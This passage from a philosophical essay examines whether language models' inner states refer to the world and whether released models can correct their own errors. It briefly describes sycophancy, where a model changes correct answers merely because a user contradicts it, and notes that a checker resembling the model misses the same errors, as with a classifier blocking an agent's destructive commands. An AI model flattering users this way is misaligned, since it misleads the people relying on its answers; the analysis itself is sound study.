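Step 2 says that a revising learner finds its states wrong. In a language model, only training changes the weights, and a separate program computes the error during training. That program no longer runs when people talk to the released model. So the revising learner is the network together with the training program, and the claim that the released model finds its states wrong needs evidence from its conversations or tool use.

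Some evidence suggests that a network can do something like learning while its weights stay fixed. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) cites work by von Oswald and colleagues, who found that networks trained to predict sequences can develop a procedure resembling the one that training uses to reduce error. It also describes an experiment in which researchers gave models a few examples matching colour words to numerical colour codes, then asked for the codes of other colours. The examples changed what counted as a good answer without changing the weights.

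However, a model can change its answer without correcting an error. Suppose a tester contradicts a model 100 times when its answer is wrong and 100 times when it is right. If the model changes its answer 90 times in the first group and 85 in the second, it does so mostly because it was contradicted. If the numbers are 90 and 5, something in the model or the conversation distinguishes real errors from false accusations. Only the second result would support step 2. The first is *sycophancy*, which *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) describes as accurately tracking the wrong target, namely what people approve of.

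### An octopus on the cable

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the castaways itself. Bender and Koller think the octopus doesn't know what the messages mean, however suitable its replies are, because it can't connect the signal "coconut" with coconuts. They think a model trained only on text is in the same position.

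Bender and Koller also thought the octopus would be detected when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so they consider an octopus that nobody detects. The argument then depends entirely on the octopus having had no contact with coconuts.

The octopus can make prediction errors. If it expects "coconut" and the castaway sends "rope", it can revise its statistics. But it would make the same revision whether its states were about coconuts or only about signals, just as the robot's states could be about the post or only about sensor readings. The robot's docking favoured the interpretation that its states were about the post. The octopus never does anything comparable, though the castaway might do it on the octopus's behalf. If he builds the catapult and it collapses, he can send a complaint,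 and the octopus can change its advice. The catapult has then affected the octopus through the castaway, much as the post affects the robot through the sensor.

The castaway is a much less reliable channel than a sensor. An echo at 4.0 m usually means that something is 4.0 m away, but people talk about things that are absent, past, possible or fictional, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, considers this a significant hurdle for any theory that derives a model's content from correlations between words and things.

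### Words that already refer

Perhaps a language model doesn't have to connect words to things itself, because the words it receives are already connected to them. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) starts from externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. A model receives only text, but that text has a history that leads back to people who dealt with the things it mentions. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this history may be enough for the model's words to refer.

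Language models have been compared with Izzy, a hypothetical person who has lived in a sensory-deprivation chamber since birth and knows the world only through a screen of text. If Izzy can refer to Paris, lack of direct contact can't be what prevents a model from referring to it. Students who have heard of Hume only from a lecturer are in a milder version of Izzy's position.

This is the most promising support for the conclusion of step 6, since a name's history can lead back to one particular person and not to his duplicate. But correction contributes nothing to it. Suppose developers stop training early, and the model gets most facts about Hume wrong. If history is enough to determine whom a name refers to, "Hume" in the model's answers still refers to Hume, and further training improves what the model says about him without changing whom it is about. The proposal also concerns words,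 so it doesn't establish that a pattern of activity inside the network refers to Hume.

Coelho Mollo and Millière address the worry that an argument from history would also cover photocopiers, which produce words with histories too. They answer that a copy means what its human author meant, whereas a language model mostly produces sentences that nobody has written before. Those new sentences have no earlier author whose meaning they could repeat as a whole.

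Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, accept that models use content that people have already connected to the world, but they say this avoids the problem of connecting symbols to things rather than solving it. They compare the claims a person reads in a model's answer with the claims a well-informed person could draw from reliable sources about the same question. The answer is sound if all of its claims are among those the sources support, and otherwise it contains a hallucination.

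An answer can be sound by this measure and still be false. Suppose all the warehouse's documents put the post 4.0 m from the door, but it is really 4.6 m away. A model that answers "4.0 m" has not hallucinated. Floridi and his co-authors separate soundness from truth for this reason, and step 4 has to get from the first to the second. A model trained to agree with good human sources describes the warehouse only as accurately as those sources do.

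### What "bat" means when nobody means it

Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye deny that history is enough. In Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, the argument has two premises:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions.
2. Language models don't have intentions of the right kind.

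To support the first premise, they imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes she is talking about one. Most people would still say that her statement is false. If so, her intention determines which kind of bat she was talking about, even though her audience had good reason to understand her differently.

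The history of the word "bat" can't settle which kind of bat is meant, because the word has been used for both. Deferring to other people doesn't help much either. If Sita only repeats a sentence she overheard, she may borrow the first speaker's meaning, but that speaker must have meant one kind of bat or the other. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add cases without ambiguous nouns. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and the glasses could belong to either. Hattiangadi and Schoubye then extend the argument to all words, since any string of letters could have belonged to a different language and meant something else.

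The first premise is stronger for "bat" than for words in general. English speakers share conventions that already rule out most meanings, and it isn't obvious that each use of "uranium" also needs an intention to select its meaning. Even for "bat", a defender of models can point to the network's activity instead of an intention. The network transforms each word according to its context, so "bat" may produce one pattern of activity in a text about caves and another in a text about cricket. If the pattern affects what the model writes next, it partly serves the same function as Sita's intention.

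Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reply that such a pattern is not an intention to talk about animals. This is their second premise, and it rests partly on the claim that training on text gives a model no information about what words refer to. The argument therefore assumes an answer to whether a model's inner states are about anything, so it can't settle that question. It also applies only to language. The robot's map entry was not an assertion, and the robot could dock without anyone intending anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can still learn truths from a model's answers.

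### What fine-tuning selects

Coelho Mollo and Millière apply theories of function and set aside reference by intention. On their account, an inner state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing, has the function of doing so, and affects the system's behavior because it carries that information. The first condition is easy to meet, because people who write about the world leave traces of it in their text. The second is harder, because training seems to give the network only the function of predicting tokens.

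Coelho Mollo and Millière's first answer appeals to fine-tuning. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and always choose the truer one. Training then strengthens patterns of activity that help the model give true answers. On their view, those patterns acquire the function of tracking the facts that make the answers true. The patterns can have this function even if the model still makes mistakes, just as a heart that stops still has the function of pumping.

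The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is a fairly marginal procedure, since models are already impressive before it, and that it would be odd if fine-tuning determined whether a model's states are about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having content are separate matters, since some simple animals have states with content and a complicated system might have none.

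Their answer faces a more serious difficulty because real judges are sometimes wrong. Suppose the judges find the true answer convincing in 90 of 100 pairs and a false answer convincing in the other 10. Their choices match "true" 90 times and "convincing" 100 times. The garden bird case has the same structure, with "prey" in place of "true" and "speck" in place of "convincing". But "prey" explained the bird's success better because its meals came from insects, whereas "convincing" explains the model's success better because its reward came from the judges' approval.

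Coelho Mollo and Millière avoid this in their example by stipulating that the judges choose only by truth. Reynolds suggests the more realistic remedy of looking at what the reward depended on. A program that runs code against tests rewards the model for code that passes, whether or not anyone finds it convincing. Tests can be incomplete, so "passes these tests" remains a rival content, but the people who write the tests can add more. Step 3 therefore depends on who or what did the correcting, as well as on how much correcting there was.

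The second, more controversial answer is that predicting text can be enough by itself in some domains. There are many more possible descriptions than situations, so a network can predict descriptions more efficiently if it tracks the situation being described. Training would then favour states that track it. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this happens at most in limited domains.

They also consider a network version of Swampman, an untrained network whose random starting weights happen to match a trained model's, and say that its states have no content. Then they imagine a network that has only learned to predict text but by luck ends up with the same weights as a fine-tuned model. On their view, this network has whatever content prediction can supply but lacks the content that the other model gained from fine-tuning. If they are right, two released models could behave identically in every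 conversation yet differ in what their states are about.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think traditional worries about determinacy are misguided once theories of content are treated as scientific explanations. Their arguments therefore support steps 3 and 4 but were not meant to support step 5.

### A model of the world or of suitable text

In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, the philosopher Quentin Ruyant (2025) starts by asking what makes a scientific model or map represent one target and not another. Similarity can't be the whole answer, because an inaccurate map of Lisbon is still a map of Lisbon. Nor can the user's intention. Someone who tries to find her way round Brussels with a map of Lisbon is misusing the map, and her intention doesn't turn it into a bad map of Brussels. Ruyant prefers the view that norms for using the map determine what it represents.

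He concludes that a language model represents a class of appropriate text, which its makers construct. They remove duplicates, insults and low-quality text before training, then fine-tune the model towards answers that people rate highly. The model mostly generates imaginary members of this class. On his view, someone who chats with a model takes part in a fiction, although the text can become a real email or a working program if a person adopts it.

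If Ruyant is right, the corrections in training show when text is inappropriate, and step 4 fails for the model as a whole. But some of the model's inner states could still be about the world. Ruyant asks what the model represents for its users, and the answer could be "suitable text" even if the network produces that text by keeping track of where things are. Similarly, a weather forecaster whose job is to write bulletins that listeners find useful still has beliefs about rain.

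### Structures inside the network

Researchers who look inside networks often find patterns that match patterns in the world, and Williams describes several examples. Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared the activity that colour words produce in three language models with a standard scheme that places colours according to how similar they look. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activity, and the match was modest but statistically significant. Gurnee and Tegmark found that they could estimate a landmark's location or an event's date from a model's activity when the input mentioned that landmark or event.

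Williams argues that such a match is not enough for representation. Structures match each other too easily, as Newman's objection to Russell showed, so the match might be a coincidence. It might also be a by-product of matching something else, such as word use. People use "violet" and "purple" in similar sentences because the colours look alike, so a network that tracked only usage would also match the colours, even though its match with usage would explain its success.

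Showing that the network represents colours would require a task at which it succeeds *because* its activity matches the colours. Williams thinks that text-only models might meet this condition, and that we need evidence to settle whether they do. A suitable task is hard to find because such a model only produces text. When it correctly writes that violet is closer to purple than to green, it has only produced a sentence, whereas the robot's docking depended on the aisle.

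A model called Othello-GPT provides better evidence that a network uses such a structure. Othello is a board game in which players place discs and turn over their opponent's. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They found that its activity carried information about which squares were occupied. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that the network recorded each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. When they altered the activity so that a disc changed from "yours" to "mine", the network's predictions changed to match the altered board.

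The network uses the activity to predict moves, so the activity isn't just correlated with the board. This supports the claim that learning by prediction can produce a state with a function. It gives only limited support to step 4, because the position of every disc follows from the list of moves. "The disc on this square is mine" and "the moves so far have such-and-such a pattern" are therefore always either both true or both false. If a computer generated the games, there may never have been a physical board. Reynolds adds that the game is finite and that its transcripts contain everything relevant. Most subjects people write about leave a much less complete record.

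### Mistake or broader meaning?

Researchers who interpret networks often search for activity that occurs when, and only when, a certain thing is present. In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, Petersen and Wentworth use a dialogue to explain why this method faces the disjunction problem. Suppose a network that cleans up blurred images has a pattern of activity for horses. When it receives a blurred picture of a cow at night, the horse pattern becomes active and the network produces a picture of a horse.

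A researcher who relies on correlation may conclude that the pattern has two unrelated meanings, but it may just mean "horse" and the network made a mistake. The correlation is the same either way, so collecting more pictures doesn't help the researcher decide between them.

Petersen and Wentworth suggest that researchers look at what training selected the network's activation pattern for, as theories of function recommend, although Wentworth doesn't commit to this solution. A reader of the dialogue proposed asking instead what the network predicts once the pattern is active. If it confidently predicts that a torch will reveal a horse, and the torch reveals a cow, the network was wrong. If it gives equal probability to brown fur and black and white patches, the pattern may mean "horse or cow at night".

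This test is useful and close to Bickhard's idea that a state anticipates what will happen next. Correction also helps answer the question, because the torch both exposes the error and supplies the material for a revision. However, "brown fur" and "black and white patches" are contents of the network's predictions, so the test uses some contents to find others. It bears on step 5 but does not explain how any of the network's states came to be about fur.

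### Orbits without forces

If the corrections in training fit several possible contents, one way to choose between them is to see how the model learns something new. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) developed a test that involves fine-tuning a trained model many times on small invented tasks and seeing how it extends each task to new cases.

For Othello, they gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the model on a few labelled games. Different orders of moves can lead to the same position. A model that works from the board should then give both games the same label, and it should often give different labels to different positions. Two scores measure this:

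respecting states = P(same label, given the same position)

distinguishing states = 1 − P(same label, given different positions)

Suppose two games reach the same position, and over 100 rounds of random labels a model gives them the same label 60 times. It scores 0.60 for respecting states on that pair, while a model that worked from the board would score 1. Suppose it also gives the same label 95 times to two different positions that allow the same next moves. It scores 0.05 for distinguishing them, while a model that had learned both labels would score about 0.5, because two random labels agree half the time.

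Vafa and colleagues found that their models tended only weakly to generalise by board position. The models seemed to generalise by which moves were legal next, which is unsurprising because training had rewarded them for predicting legal moves.

This is compatible with the earlier work on Othello-GPT, because a network can contain information about the board and use it to predict moves, yet rely on something else when it learns a new task. Vafa and colleagues point out that being able to read several different things from a network's activity doesn't show which one the network is using. If content depends on how the network came to succeed at the original task, as on a theory like Shea's, the earlier work matters more. The later work may matter more on a forward-looking theory, because it shows where further learning leads.

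Their main experiment concerned planets. Kepler could predict where planets would be, but Newton explained their motion by a force that also applies to other problems:

force = G × (mass of sun × mass of planet) / distance²

Under Newton's law of gravitation, the force on a planet falls to a quarter if its distance from the sun doubles. Vafa and colleagues used Newton's laws to simulate many solar systems, omitting the small forces between planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals as long sequences. A network trained to continue these sequences predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems that were not in its training data.

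The researchers then fine-tuned the network on a small number of examples where the correct output was the force on a planet. If the network had organised its predictions around Newton's laws, these few examples should have been enough, but the forces it predicted were inaccurate. When the researchers used a program to find the formula that best described those forces, the result made no physical sense, and the formula differed between sets of data.

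The orbits gave the network almost no information about the planet's mass, one of the factors in Newton's formula, because a planet much lighter than its sun follows nearly the same orbit whatever its own mass. But for a single planet, this factor only makes every force larger or smaller in the same proportion, so the missing information can't explain why the forces changed with distance in the wrong way.

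The experiment is good evidence that a network can be corrected successfully many times without learning the theory a physicist would use. The network's states could still be about something, perhaps positions, which were all it was trained to predict. For step 5, the result is a reason not to choose among contents by how well they would explain the data to us. "Force" explains the orbits best, but the network had learned something else that fitted the same corrections. The network was built for this one task, so the result doesn't show what a large language model has learned about gravity.

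### Inherited and live correction

Reynolds holds that even if the arguments for content succeed, so that the same models' states really are about lead, coconuts and Hume, nothing follows about the models' ability to find their own mistakes.

Suppose a laboratory measures the lead in a sample with a calibrated instrument and reports that the sample contains 3.2 mg. A text-only model writes the same sentence because numbers like that are common in such reports. Both sentences have the same truth conditions. If the sample had contained 5 mg, the laboratory would have reported a different amount, but the model would have written the same sentence.

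Reynolds calls the laboratory's connection *live*. The model has at most an *inherited* connection. People have corrected one another's claims about lead for centuries, and the text they left behind reflects those corrections. A model trained on that text can benefit, but only if people were aiming at the truth when they made the corrections. He notes that propaganda also leaves lasting patterns in text, and a model could inherit those just as easily. In any case, once training has stopped, later changes in the facts cannot affect the weights.

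To repair a new error, Reynolds says, a system needs a connected path with five features:

- Changes in the thing it is tracking reach the system.
- It can register a mismatch.
- The check doesn't simply repeat the original error.
- The mismatch is specific enough to guide a response.
- The response actually improves the result.

The noise filter lacked the fourth feature, because nothing in it distinguished the effect of a wrong weight from the pilot's voice. A thermometer lacks the fifth feature if everyone ignores its correct alarms.

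The third feature is easy to overlook when one model checks another. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and each of two possible checkers correctly judges 900 of the answers.

| | Checker similar to the model | Independent checker |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers it catches | 20 | 90 |
| Wrong answers it approves | 80 | 10 |
| Right answers it rejects | 20 | 90 |

The two checkers are equally accurate, but the similar one shares most of the model's blind spots. The independent one catches four and a half times as many errors but raises more false alarms. Whether the extra errors caught outweigh the false alarms depends on what the system does with a rejected answer, so Reynolds recommends measuring repairs and harmful interventions together. He also proposes experiments to test his distinctions. In one, researchers would try both a search of medical records and a measuring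 tool on two sets of questions, one that records can answer and one that depends on a patient's current condition. Each aid should help mainly with the set that needs it. His paper reports no results from real systems.

Reynolds claims that a system can have content without being able to repair its errors. This is compatible with step 1, which says that a system has content if it can find one of its states wrong. His claim counts only against those who think that nothing can have content unless it can recognise its own errors.

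It is a stronger objection to a careless use of step 2, such as arguing that language models have content because their training shows that they are learners that correct themselves. Training against a checker can have all five features while the checker runs and none of them afterwards. Reynolds remarks that a model that learned arithmetic this way still can't determine whether today's figure is right. If the model's states have content, they have it because of past corrections, as on Millikan's and Shea's theories, and the released model need not be able to make further corrections.

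### An agent that keeps notes

Tools can restore live correction. Suppose a language model controls the warehouse robot and keeps a file of notes that lists post 7 as 4.0 m from the door. The agent requests a range reading, gets 4.6 m, compares it with the count of wheel turns and rewrites the note. The agent will load the changed file again tomorrow, though its weights remain the same. By the definition used so far, this is revision, because the file is part of the structure from which the agent derives its expectations.

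Besides the language model, the system that does the revising includes the file, the sensor and the program that passes text between them. Reynolds draws a similar boundary when he discusses a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. A separate classifier examines each action that the agent proposes and blocks those it classifies as destructive or irreversible. The model may not detect a problem with a command that the classifier stops, so only the two together can detect the error. Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the files it was protecting, but nobody measured whether this made the classifier's mistakes more independent of the model's.

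For step 4, the agent is in about the same position as the original robot. If it drives 4.6 m and docks, its success depends on the aisle as well as the text it received. For step 6, the agent's note contains a name that people already use, which the robot lacked.

Suppose staff call one post "post 7", but its number plate hangs on the post next to it. An agent reads the plate, measures the neighbouring post and writes "Post 7 is 4.6 m from the door." If the name's history determines what the note is about, the note is about the post staff call post 7, and it may be false. If the source of the measurements determines this, the note is about the neighbouring post and is true. Further range readings won't reveal the mix-up, because they will match the note. The agent could discover it by asking staff to point out post 7 or by finding an old floor plan. It would then have to decide whether to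 correct the distance or the name, and the measurements alone give no reason to prefer either.
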